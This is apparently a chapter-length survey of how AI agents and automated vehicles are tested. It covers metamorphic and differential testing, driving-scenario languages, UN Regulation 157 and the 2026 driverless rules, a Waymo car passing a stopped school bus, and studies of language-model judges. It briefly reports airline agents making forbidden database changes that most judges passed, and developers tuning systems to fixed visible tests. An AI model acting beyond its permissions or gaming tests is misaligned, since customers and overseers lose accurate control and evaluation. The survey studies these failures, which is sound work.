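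Comparing end states avoids much of this trouble with wording. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Its relation is that a reworded task should lead to an equivalent end state, even if the agent takes different steps or phrases its reply differently. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. These percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, a drop of 14 runs on a small set of tasks. GPT-4o had almost the same pass rate with the harder wording.

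But in ReliabilityBench the correct result is known, because every task has a program that checks the end state. If the task is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, for example, the program checks that Bob has a confirmed seat on the $300 flight and not the $500 one. Rewording therefore adds tests for tasks that already have an oracle. An airline with no reference for a request would have to compare the end states from the two wordings, as `test_rewording` does, which is a weaker check.

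### When both runs are wrong

An airline agent that cancels every reservation on request would pass `test_rewording` every time, because the relation detects only inconsistency.

Cho and colleagues used benchmarks with known correct answers, so they could check the model's answer to each original input. In the task about whether one sentence follows from another, this first answer was wrong in about 29% of the tests. In 23% of all tests, the first answer was wrong but the relation still held, so checking the relation missed about four fifths of the wrong first answers. In another 11%, the relation failed although the first answer was right. Many of these failures probably come from a wrong second answer, which checking only the original input would not have found.

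A test can also require the agent's decision to change, as in Rehan's directional tests. Suppose insurance is the customer's only ground for cancelling, and the tester changes the reason from illness to a change of plan. The decision must then change too, so the agent that always cancels fails the test, as does one that always refuses. The tester has to know which facts matter under the rulebook, but doesn't have to specify the correct decision for either request.

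Other relations can expose poor choices by a policy that always completes its task. Zheng and colleagues describe NoD-DGMT, a method for simulated household robots that reports a violation when a changed scene leads to a more efficient plan than the original. For example, adding a chair to a room can't shorten the best route, so if the robot then takes a shorter route, its original one was longer than necessary. This finds safe but wasteful behaviour that a crash check can't detect, without computing the best route.

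### When the relation doesn't hold

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of requests. In 20 pairs the agent makes a real mistake that breaks the relation. In another 50, the new wording changed the meaning, so the agent was right to act differently. The test raises 70 alarms, and the share of real faults among them is

$$\frac{20}{20 + 50} \approx 29\%,$$

even though the relation was valid for 95% of the pairs. Real faults are rare here, so a small share of bad pairs is enough to outnumber them. As the agent improves, the share of real alarms falls further unless the pairs improve as well.

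Bad pairs are easy to create by accident. A language model asked to reword "I can't travel any more" might write "I'm no longer fit to travel". That changes the reason for cancelling from a change of plan to an illness, for which an insured customer is allowed to cancel. The tester can catch bad pairs by checking that the two requests mean the same thing. If this removes 40 of the 50 bad pairs, 20 of the remaining 30 alarms are real, or 67%. Only the 70 pairs that raised an alarm need checking, and comparing two short requests takes much less time than reading two conversations.

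The 62% rate of real faults that Cho and colleagues found can't be applied directly to other test suites, because they took the same number of violations from each combination of model, task and relation. A relation that raised thousands of alarms therefore counted no more than one that raised a few. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the system and tracking the failure rate whenever the model or prompt changes. This is sensible even when the relations are imperfect. If the pairs stay the same, false alarms from bad pairs should stay roughly constant, so a jump in the failure rate suggests that the system has changed.

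### A baseline with identical inputs

A policy that varies from run to run can break a relation even if the tester changes nothing. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels with probability $p = 0.1$, whatever the wording. Two independent runs then end differently with probability

$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%.$$

A tester who saw the agent act differently on 18% of reworded pairs might wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to wording. The wording has no effect, and the agent's fault has another cause.

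The tester needs a baseline for how often two runs on the same input produce different actions. If the actions differ 18% of the time for identical requests and 25% of the time for reworded ones, only the extra 7 percentage points can come from the rewording, and with few runs even that difference could be chance.

LLMorph includes such a baseline among its 36 relations. It leaves the input unchanged and requires the same answer. This relation failed in 10% of tests, compared with an average of 18% across all relations. The relation that changes capital letters also failed in 10%, and the one that adds spaces failed in 12%, so these changes probably didn't cause most of those failures. The answer "cirque" is still wrong, but the extra spaces may not have caused it.

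Cho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such variation is not a major concern. They repeated all 99,099 failed tests until each had ten runs. Of these, 28% failed every time and 62% failed more than half the time. Failing every time is good evidence that the change matters, because two runs of a model that chooses between two answers with fixed odds disagree at most half the time. But chance could explain many of the 38% that failed in five runs or fewer, so the conclusion seems too optimistic for anyone who runs each pair only once.

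### Comparing two policies

The closest alternative to metamorphic testing is differential testing, which He and colleagues used with their challenger policies. It runs two policies on the same input, so the tester does not need a metamorphic relation or risk changing the input's meaning by rewording it. But without a reward or some other standard, a difference shows only that the policies disagree. If one airline agent cancels a reservation and the other refuses, the tester still has to find out which was right.

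Shared errors are the main weakness of comparing two agents. Suppose two agents each decide 1,000 cancellation requests and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 10 requests. They then disagree on about 180, and the comparison exposes about 90 of the first agent's 100 errors. If they share 80 errors, they disagree on only 40 requests, and the comparison exposes 20 of the first agent's errors. Each agent's error rate is the same in both cases, but a tester could easily mistake the drop in disagreements for an improvement. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the agents will still agree on the errors they share.

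Policies often have a common source that can give them the same errors. Two agents may use the same underlying model, and two driving networks may have learned from the same recordings. Zheng and colleagues warn that when one language model writes tests for another from the same family, overlapping training data or similar built-in tendencies may distort the results. They recommend using different model families to write the tests, run them and judge the answers. Choosing two agents from different families should help differential testing for the same reason, but models from different companies may still have learned the same mistakes from the same public text.

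Successive versions of one policy probably share the most errors, but comparing them can still show what an update has changed. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, a tool that combines differential and metamorphic testing for this purpose. CoCoMagic searches for a driving scenario and a change to it, such as different weather or an extra pedestrian, for which one version violates a metamorphic relation much more than the other. If the old version slows by 2 m/s in the rain and the new one speeds up by 1 m/s, the new version is the one that violates the relation, so testers can tell it is faulty without knowing the right speed. In a driving simulator, CoCoMagic found more distinct, severe differences than simpler search methods did.

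However, the search scores scenarios by how differently the two versions behave, so a scenario in which both speed up equally in the rain scores zero. The tester has to run the rain test on the new version alone to find that fault.

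## How are scenarios and pass criteria written for automated driving?

In automated driving, a scenario describes a situation on the road and how it unfolds. Engineers derive concrete tests from it, and someone has to write one before CoCoMagic can vary the weather on a drive. Unlike a Gherkin scenario, a driving scenario usually has no *Then* line, so engineers need a separate criterion to decide whether the car passed.

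### From miles to scenarios

Developers of self-driving cars used to cite mainly the miles their cars had driven and how often a human had to take over. Driving on real roads presents situations in their natural proportions, so the faults that appear are mostly the ones that matter there. But most miles are uneventful, and an hour behind another car on a quiet motorway reveals almost nothing about how a controller reacts when someone cuts in 15 metres ahead. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers (the calculation is in a later section). In principle, the developer must restart the count after every software change, and cannot replay the same traffic for the new version.

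A simulator can replay one hard cut-in thousands of times on every version of a controller, but this only measures how often the controller crashes per cut-in. Converting that to crashes per mile requires road data on how often hard cut-ins occur. If a controller crashes in 5% of them, a car that meets one every 10,000 miles will crash every 200,000 miles on average, while a car that meets one every million miles will crash every 20 million.

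### One cut-in at three levels

PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, made it common to write scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "On a motorway, a slower car moves from the right-hand lane into the automated car's lane, a short way ahead of it." A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters and their ranges, and a *concrete scenario* has one value for each parameter. With made-up ranges, the cut-in could look like this:

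| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 20 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 10 to 30 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.3 to 1.8 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Gap once the other car has drifted 0.375 m | 5 to 60 m | 18 m |

The 0.375 m is the drift at which a UN regulation, discussed below, assumes that a careful driver would notice the cut-in.

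With ten values per parameter, this logical scenario yields 10,000 concrete tests. A falsification tool could search the ranges instead. Either way, the choice of ranges limits what the tests can find. If the gap starts at 10 m, no test will include a driver who cuts in at 7 m. The ranges also produce some useless tests. If the automated car drives at 20 m/s and the other at 30 m/s, the other car pulls away and there is nothing to avoid.

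### What a scenario language adds

A table of ranges doesn't specify the order of events or how one car's motion depends on another's. ASAM OpenSCENARIO, a pair of standards from an industry body for automotive testing, can express both. One of them uses XML, a text format for structured data, and mainly describes concrete scenarios. The other is a small programming language that can also describe logical ones. In slightly simplified form, the cut-in could be:

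```
scenario cut_in:
    other: vehicle
    do serial:
        approach: parallel:
            ego.drive() with:
                speed([20mps..36mps])
            other.drive() with:
                speed([2mps..15mps], slower_than: ego)
                lane(side_of: ego, side: right)
                position([5m..60m], ahead_of: ego, at: end)
        move_over: parallel:
            ego.drive()
            other.drive() with:
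                lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
```

Here `ego` is the car under test. The two phases run in sequence, and both cars drive at the same time within each phase. The condition `slower_than: ego` requires the other car to drive slower than `ego`, which rules out useless tests in which it pulls away.

The other car's actions should depend on what the car under test does, because the tester doesn't control the car under test. Suppose a script makes the other car change lanes after 12 seconds. If a new version of the controller drives a little slower, the gap at 12 seconds may be 50 m instead of 18 m, and the test passes without a real cut-in. A scenario language lets the tester trigger the lane change at a set gap instead of a set time.

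A common language also lets different simulators run the same scenario. In *Certification of AVs*, a set of slides on how regulators might approve automated vehicles, Balcombe (2020) expected official scenarios to be written in OpenSCENARIO and ideally stored in an international database. Manufacturers would submit simulation results for these scenarios. The UN rules of 2026 took a different approach.

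### Crashes that nobody could avoid

The simplest pass criterion is that the car doesn't collide with anything. This criterion passes a car that misses a cyclist by five centimetres, and fails a car that another driver hits from behind at a red light. It also fails every controller when another vehicle cuts in so close that no driver could have avoided the crash.

UN Regulation No. 157 addresses the last problem. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and it forbids them to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide which cut-ins are preventable, its guidance models a careful human driver:

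1. The driver notices the cut-in when the other car has drifted 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, which is more than ordinary wandering.
2. Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.59 m/s², and stays there.

In the concrete scenario, the automated car drives 10 m/s faster than the car that cuts in. While the driver reacts, the gap shrinks by

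$$10 \times (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5\ \text{m}.$$

If the braking builds up evenly, the gap shrinks during those 0.6 seconds by a further

$$10 \times 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 7.59 \times 0.6^2 = 5.54\ \text{m},$$

and the difference in speed falls to 7.72 m/s. Full braking removes the rest over

$$\frac{7.72^2}{2 \times 7.59} = 3.93\ \text{m}.$$

The total is 21.0 m. If the gap is larger than that when the driver notices the cut-in, the driver avoids the crash. Otherwise the cars collide:

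| Gap at the moment of noticing | Model driver |
|---|---|
| 15 m | hits the other car at 9.2 m/s |
| 18 m | hits it at 6.7 m/s |
| 20 m | hits it at 3.8 m/s |
| 22 m | avoids it by 1 m |

The speeds are relative to the other car. A controller that crashes in the concrete scenario, where the gap is 18 m, is therefore excused, but the same crash with a gap of 22 m counts as a failure.

The main text of the regulation contains a second criterion for cut-ins, and it gives a different answer. It looks at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The system must avoid a crash if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

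$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35\ \text{seconds},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed in m/s. For 10 m/s this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.9 m wide, its wheel gets there about 0.7 seconds after the drift of 0.375 m, so the gap at the earlier moment was about 19 m. With a gap of 20 m, then, the system has to avoid a crash that the model driver would have. It is reasonable to expect a computer to react faster than a person, but a tester has to know which of the two criteria a pass refers to.

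The model driver can also only brake. A real driver might steer away, or see that the other car is stuck behind a lorry and slow down before it pulls out. A later version of the regulation added a second model, in which the driver can brake gently before the situation becomes critical. Whether a crash counts as unavoidable therefore depends on the model, and fewer crashes do when the modelled driver looks further ahead.

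### Traffic rules as formulas

Many traffic offences involve no crash, and the model driver has nothing to offer on whether a car should have given way. For these, testers can write the traffic rule in temporal logic. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, use a rule on overtaking a bicycle as their main example:

$$(\text{behind} \wedge \text{safe} \wedge F\,\text{in front}) \ \Rightarrow\ X(\text{safe}\ U\ \text{in front}).$$

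"Behind" and "in front" give the car's position relative to the bicycle, and "safe" means the car is a safe distance from it. $X$ means "from the next moment". The formula means that if the car starts behind the bicycle at a safe distance and later gets in front of it, the car must stay a safe distance away until it is in front.

A car that never overtakes satisfies this rule, because the precondition (the part before the arrow) is always false. A tester could run thousands of random drives, see no violations, and learn nothing about overtaking. Hand-written scenarios avoid this problem, but they usually show only one or two of the ways a car can overtake.

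STADA generates scenarios from the precondition itself. It takes four steps:

1. It lists the different ways to make the precondition true. An "A or B" becomes three separate cases: only A, only B, and both. For each case, STADA draws up graphs of which road users stand in which relation to the car, up to a maximum number of each type. It removes impossible graphs, such as one with a vehicle both ahead of and behind another, and then duplicates.
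2. For each remaining graph, it places the car and the other road users on a map, using the scenario language Scenic.
3. It computes possible routes for everyone and selects routes that are far apart from one another, so that the tests include different manoeuvres.
4. It runs the scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and checks the recordings against the formula.

The number of graphs grows quickly. One vehicle can meet the condition "a vehicle is to the left of the car or behind it" in three ways, by being to the left, behind, or both. Two interchangeable vehicles can meet it in nine ways, before STADA removes any impossible ones.

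The precondition of the overtaking rule can be met only if the car under test decides to overtake. STADA can give that car a route but can't control its pedals, so it slows down vehicles ahead of the car and speeds up those behind it. This keeps the vehicles close together, which is when traffic rules tend to apply.

Saha and colleagues tested STADA on two driving agents against three other ways of generating scenarios. They counted, at three levels of detail, how many of the different ways to meet the preconditions each method produced. STADA covered more than twice as many as the best competitor at the finest level and 75% more at the coarsest. It also matched the best competitor's coverage with a sixth of the simulations, which saves a lot of time when each one takes minutes. Covering more situations gives the car more chances to make a mistake, but whether it makes one depends on the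 car, so these figures don't measure how many faults each method finds. The tests also come from traffic in which the other vehicles all stay close to one vehicle, so the share of failed tests is weak evidence of how often a car would fail on ordinary roads.

The choice of scenarios and criteria can change which system looks better. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four driving networks in critical traffic situations and compared the results with the same networks' scores on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking. The two assessments differed significantly, which the paper attributes to how each method chooses test cases and measures risk.

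### How real does the simulation have to be?

The calculation for the cut-in shows how much a small simulator error can matter. Suppose the simulated brakes reach 0.774 g, but the real ones reach only 0.6 g on a damp road. The model driver then needs a gap of 22.9 m instead of 21.0 m. If the simulator leaves out the 0.2 seconds that the real car needs to process its camera images, the real car closes another 2 m before it brakes. With either error, a controller with the same reactions and brakes as the model driver would pass the simulated test at 22 m and crash on the road.

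Guidance from the University of York requires evidence that a simulation is faithful before its results can justify less road testing. It also calls for some tests with real vehicles in every case, because simulation is better at showing that a system copes with known hazards than with unknown ones.

Engineers in the industry seem to share the concern. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) collected twelve open questions about testing from staff at one carmaker and had five practitioners rate them from 1 to 5. The question of how to validate a simulator's credibility averaged 4.2. Only two questions scored higher, both at 4.4, and both concerned systems in which a single network turns camera images into steering. The question of how to systematically define scenario-based tests averaged 3.4. Five people at one company are a very small sample. Song and colleagues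 also found 17 papers relevant to the top two questions, of which 16 were about generating dangerous scenarios and only one was about how to argue that the testing was complete.

Some simulations leave out the cameras and give the decision software a ready-made description of the scene, such as "car ahead, 18 m, 20 m/s". These tests are fast and isolate errors in the decisions, but they can't find cases where the car fails to recognise what is in front of it.

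### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules cover roads from motorways to complex city streets. Regulation No. 157 remains in place for lane keeping.

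There are two texts because there are two treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle and other member countries recognise the approval. It isn't in force yet. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each member is expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into its national rules, and has to give a reason if it can't.

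Both texts centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the roads and conditions it was designed for. Those roads and conditions are its operational design domain. Scenario tests supply part of the evidence. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells scenario-testing software, quotes the main provisions of Regulation No. 185:

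- The manufacturer must describe how it finds and generates scenarios, and these must include normal driving, critical situations and technical failures.
- It must explain how it selects scenarios from the range of possible ones, including some in which the system has to start a fallback response because it can't continue normally.
- It must set out its "methodology, metrics, and targets" for covering the operational design domain and its boundaries.
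- The results from simulation, test track and public roads must together be sufficient for the claims in the safety case.

Foretellix calls sufficient coverage "a pass/fail criterion", but the text it quotes requires only "reasonable coverage" and leaves the metric and the target to the manufacturer. For the cut-in, a manufacturer would have to justify starting its gaps at 5 m and show how it searched the ranges. An assessor would then decide whether the explanation is good enough. Two manufacturers could both report 95% coverage of quite different lists. A later section covers what such lists can contain.

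The drafters deliberately moved away from fixed tests. In meeting records included in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explains that the draft rules put less weight on strict tests with fixed pass marks. They depend more on how the manufacturer manages safety, on its safety case, and on what it monitors and reports once the vehicles are in use.

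Balcombe argued in 2020 that defining track tests for every combination of system and operating area isn't feasible, and that the list would need constant updating. A robotaxi in a city centre and a lorry on a motorway face few of the same hazards. A developer can also tune a system to a fixed list of tests, as with the visible tests for a language-model agent.

Assessors can still run their own confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposes interpreting the provision for these tests so that the assessor chooses scenarios based on the system, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be run in simulation. They are a bit like a hidden test set, except that the manufacturer's documents help determine which scenarios are included.

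The new rules still require an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but they no longer attach numbers to this standard, and the manufacturer has to explain how it applies it. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal for the accompanying guidance, mentions comparing the system with a reference driver, as in Regulation No. 157, or with a description of good driving behaviour. A related draft, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that no single approach is presumed to be better.

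Under Regulation No. 157, anyone with a recording of the cut-in can calculate whether the crash was avoidable. The drawback of the new rules' flexibility is that the oracle for the whole system is a person who reads an argument and decides whether it is convincing. Monitoring in service partly guards against mistakes in that judgement, because it can reveal failures that neither the manufacturer nor the assessor thought to test, but only after they have happened in traffic.

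### Waymo and the school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a stopped school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. Few traffic rules are clearer, and the formula is short:

$$G(\text{signals active} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{pass the bus}).$$

During the 2025/2026 school year, the Austin school district reported several cases of driverless Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses. According to the US transport safety board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), the US road safety agency opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025, and Waymo informed the agency on 10 December of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

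A month later, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The weather was clear and dry. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

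The failure was in perceiving whether the rule's condition was met. The car's software didn't determine whether the signals were active, and the person who made that judgment got it wrong. The rule itself was not the problem, since the car had stopped and its question was the right one.

A test oracle can easily miss this kind of failure. If the checker takes "signals active" from the car's own records, and those records include the worker's "No", the condition in the formula is false and the run passes, for the same reason as the car that never overtakes a bicycle. To catch the violation, the checker needs an independent source for the condition. In Austin, that source was video from the bus's cameras, which record vehicles passing its stop arms. A simulator can also supply the true state of the bus, as long as the oracle uses that state and not the car's version of it.

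The other criteria don't help much here. There was no collision, so a crash check passes the run, and the model driver in Regulation No. 157 covers only crash avoidance. Comparing the Waymo car with the drivers who were there would make it look ordinary, because five of them also passed the bus. A competent and careful driver would have remained stopped, which is presumably why the UN rules don't use the average driver as their standard.

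A scenario test for this case would also have to include the camera images and the remote worker, with the worker's answer as a parameter that can be right, wrong or late. A simulation that left these out and gave the decision software "school bus, signals active" as input would probably have shown the car waiting correctly. The fuller test could show whether the car drives past extended stop arms because the worker said it could.

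After the recall, the school district reported another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. When the NTSB published its account on 3 March 2026, it was still investigating the probable cause and had not explained why the worker answered "No". The worker may have had a poor view, too little time or a badly designed screen, and each would call for a different test.

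## Can a language model decide whether a test has passed?

Under the new UN driving rules, an assessor reads the safety case and gives the final verdict. An airline agent, however, may hold thousands of conversations a day, too many for people to read. Trace checks only cover rules that a program can evaluate, and some requirements exist only in prose, such as an instruction to be empathetic. A live airline also lacks the reference database that τ²-bench provides. Many companies therefore use a judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent handled it correctly.

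The main judge in Im's study of τ²-bench was GPT-4.1 mini. It received the customer's instructions, the conversation, the agent's tool calls and the first 600 characters of each tool result, but not the rulebook or the correct final database. It returned "pass" or "fail" with a reason. Im called it twice for each run and counted a split verdict as a pass. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, cost only about three cents per run.

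### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict whenever it evaluates the same run. It is valid if its verdicts match the quality they are supposed to measure. Repeatability is easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know the correct verdicts, but a repeatable judge may not be valid. For example, a judge that passes every run is perfectly repeatable but misses every failure.

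*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on choosing the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability. But Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, even though it saw every pair in both orders. The best models had almost no position bias.

Agreement with people can mislead too. If people pass 90% of runs and a judge passes 90% at random, they agree on 82% of runs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

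$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the random judge.

On a benchmark of human preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it, because 85% agreement with two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure excludes. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.88. A model that judges correctness well may therefore be only mediocre at judging preferences.

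*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing a judge model in two steps. The tester first checks that the judge's verdicts stay consistent when the wording of its prompt changes. The tester then compares the verdicts with people's, but only if the judge passes the first check.

### SpecEval: testing a developer's published rules

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, turned each statement in three such documents into a set of tests:

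1. GPT-4.1 invents situations in which the statement matters. For "be rationally optimistic", one is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
2. It writes prompts for each situation, answers them, and scores its answers from 1 to 5. The scores guide the next round of prompts.
3. After three rounds, the researchers keep 20 prompts per statement, chosen to cover the whole range of scores.
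4. Each model under test answers the prompts. A judge reads the answer, the statement, and examples of good and bad answers. It returns true or false, an explanation and a confidence score.

The 118 statements gave 2,360 prompts. The main measure, "three-way consistency", is the share of answers that pass when a developer's own model writes the answers and judges them against the developer's document. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

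These figures can't be used to rank the developers, because each developer's model was tested against a different document and scored by a different judge. Google's Gemini, for example, was tested against rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The figures also don't estimate how often the models break their rules in ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts that drew both good and bad answers from GPT-4.1. A model that misreads a statement the same way when answering and judging would score 100%. Ahmed and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging over judges from all three developers, which gave similar scores.

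Ahmed and colleagues also asked three paid annotators to label 60 answers. The annotators barely agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Their kappas with the judges ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. Ahmed and colleagues point out that, on average, each annotator agreed with the judges at least as well as with the other annotators. This is weak support for the judges, because the annotators agreed with one another so little. Ahmed and colleagues also say that nearly all the answers deserved the same label, which tends to make kappa low. The check therefore neither confirms nor refutes the judges' verdicts.

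Judges can agree on a verdict that few people would want. In one case, a user's friend is unconscious beside a pool, an ambulance is on its way, and the user asks how to perform CPR. Three models gave instructions, and all three judges marked the responses as violations. Under OpenAI's statement on preventing imminent harm, the model should disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues say the judges followed the statement's narrow wording instead of its spirit. But the judges seem to have applied the statement correctly, so the problem is mainly with its wording.

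### What judges' disagreements reveal

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such faults on a larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. They gave the requests to twelve models and picked out the requests on which the answers differed most.

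Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models. Each judge read OpenAI's entire specification and returned "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Claude flagged 48% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, and the other two each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and the kappa for all three was 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 passed the curriculum because it contained no false statements, while Claude failed it for deliberately leaving out well-established science. The specification requires factual accuracy but doesn't settle whether an omission can violate that requirement.

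How a tester combines the judges' verdicts can matter more than the choice of judge. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, the share on which all five models failed rose from 9.7% under a majority vote to 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

Looking at where judges disagree is an easy way to find passages that need an example or a clearer definition, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the text is sound, as the CPR case shows. The requests were deliberately hard, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

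### Judging the airline agent

Im's study tests judges on runs that also have a reference answer. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, which differed in their safeguards on database changes, for a total of 2,160 runs.

When the judge assessed runs again, it repeated its verdict on 98.2% of them. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the judge passed about 96% of all runs. A judge that passed 95% at random would agree with itself about 90% of the time.

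The judge agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2% of runs. A judge that passed every run would have agreed on 53.4%, the share that final-state scoring passed. The counts imply a kappa of about 0.07. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that final-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that final-state scoring passed.

Final-state scoring makes mistakes of its own, which a later section covers, so Im also needed human labels. Two annotators reviewed 120 runs without seeing any automated verdict. They decided whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the rulebook, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes and found 55 runs correct on all three questions. This table shows how each oracle handled those runs when the judges read full transcripts:

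| Oracle | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with rulebook | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with rulebook | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with rulebook | 0 | 40 |
| Trace check | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 9 |

The rulebook made almost no difference to the weaker judges. With the rulebook, Sol caught every forbidden change but marked 40 of the 55 correct runs as failures, so an airline would have to recheck many good conversations.

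However, some of those 40 may contain real breaches. The annotators at first agreed on rulebook compliance in only 65% of runs. They then settled on a looser standard, under which a run complies if its final state does, even if the agent made and corrected mistakes. A judge that applied every procedural rule would fail many such runs. Even after this change, the annotators agreed on only 74% of runs, with a kappa of 0.31. The main judge (with or without the rulebook), the trace check and final-state scoring all matched the annotators on compliance no better than always answering "compliant" would.

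The trace check was certain to score perfectly on the 11 cases, because it fails every unexpected change and Im defined the cases as unexpected changes that the annotators also judged wrong. In the broader set of 53 runs where the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, the trace check caught 24 and Sol without the rulebook caught 34. Most of the runs that the trace check missed had an expected change with the wrong content or timing.

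The check also depends on knowledge that deployed services lack. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance, for each type of request, whether a change should occur. That might work for a request to see a booking, which should never change anything. It doesn't work for cancellations, because whether the booking should change depends on the fare, the insurance and the reason. The airline would need something like the `may_cancel` function from the property-based test.

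### A judge of formal specifications

A judge's mistakes are easier to count when a program can prove them. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate 581 programming-contest problems into formal specifications for Verus, a tool that proves Rust programs correct. They then ran each specification on concrete test cases, including inputs that contestants had written to break one another's solutions.

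One problem requires pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that at least one number in each pair be odd. This specification accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3, so Verus could certify a program that gives wrong answers.

GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 527 specifications that compiled. The test cases accepted 336 and rejected 191. The researchers then had the same model judge its own specifications from the problem statement and a few examples:

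| | Test cases accepted | Test cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge missed 26% of the specifications with a proven fault. It was still a useful filter, since 86% of the specifications it accepted passed the test cases, compared with 64% of all the specifications. The 26 specifications in the bottom row may not all be false alarms, because a specification can pass every available test case and still be wrong. The judge was the same model that wrote the specifications, and a different model might have caught more faults.

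### Narrower questions and better evidence

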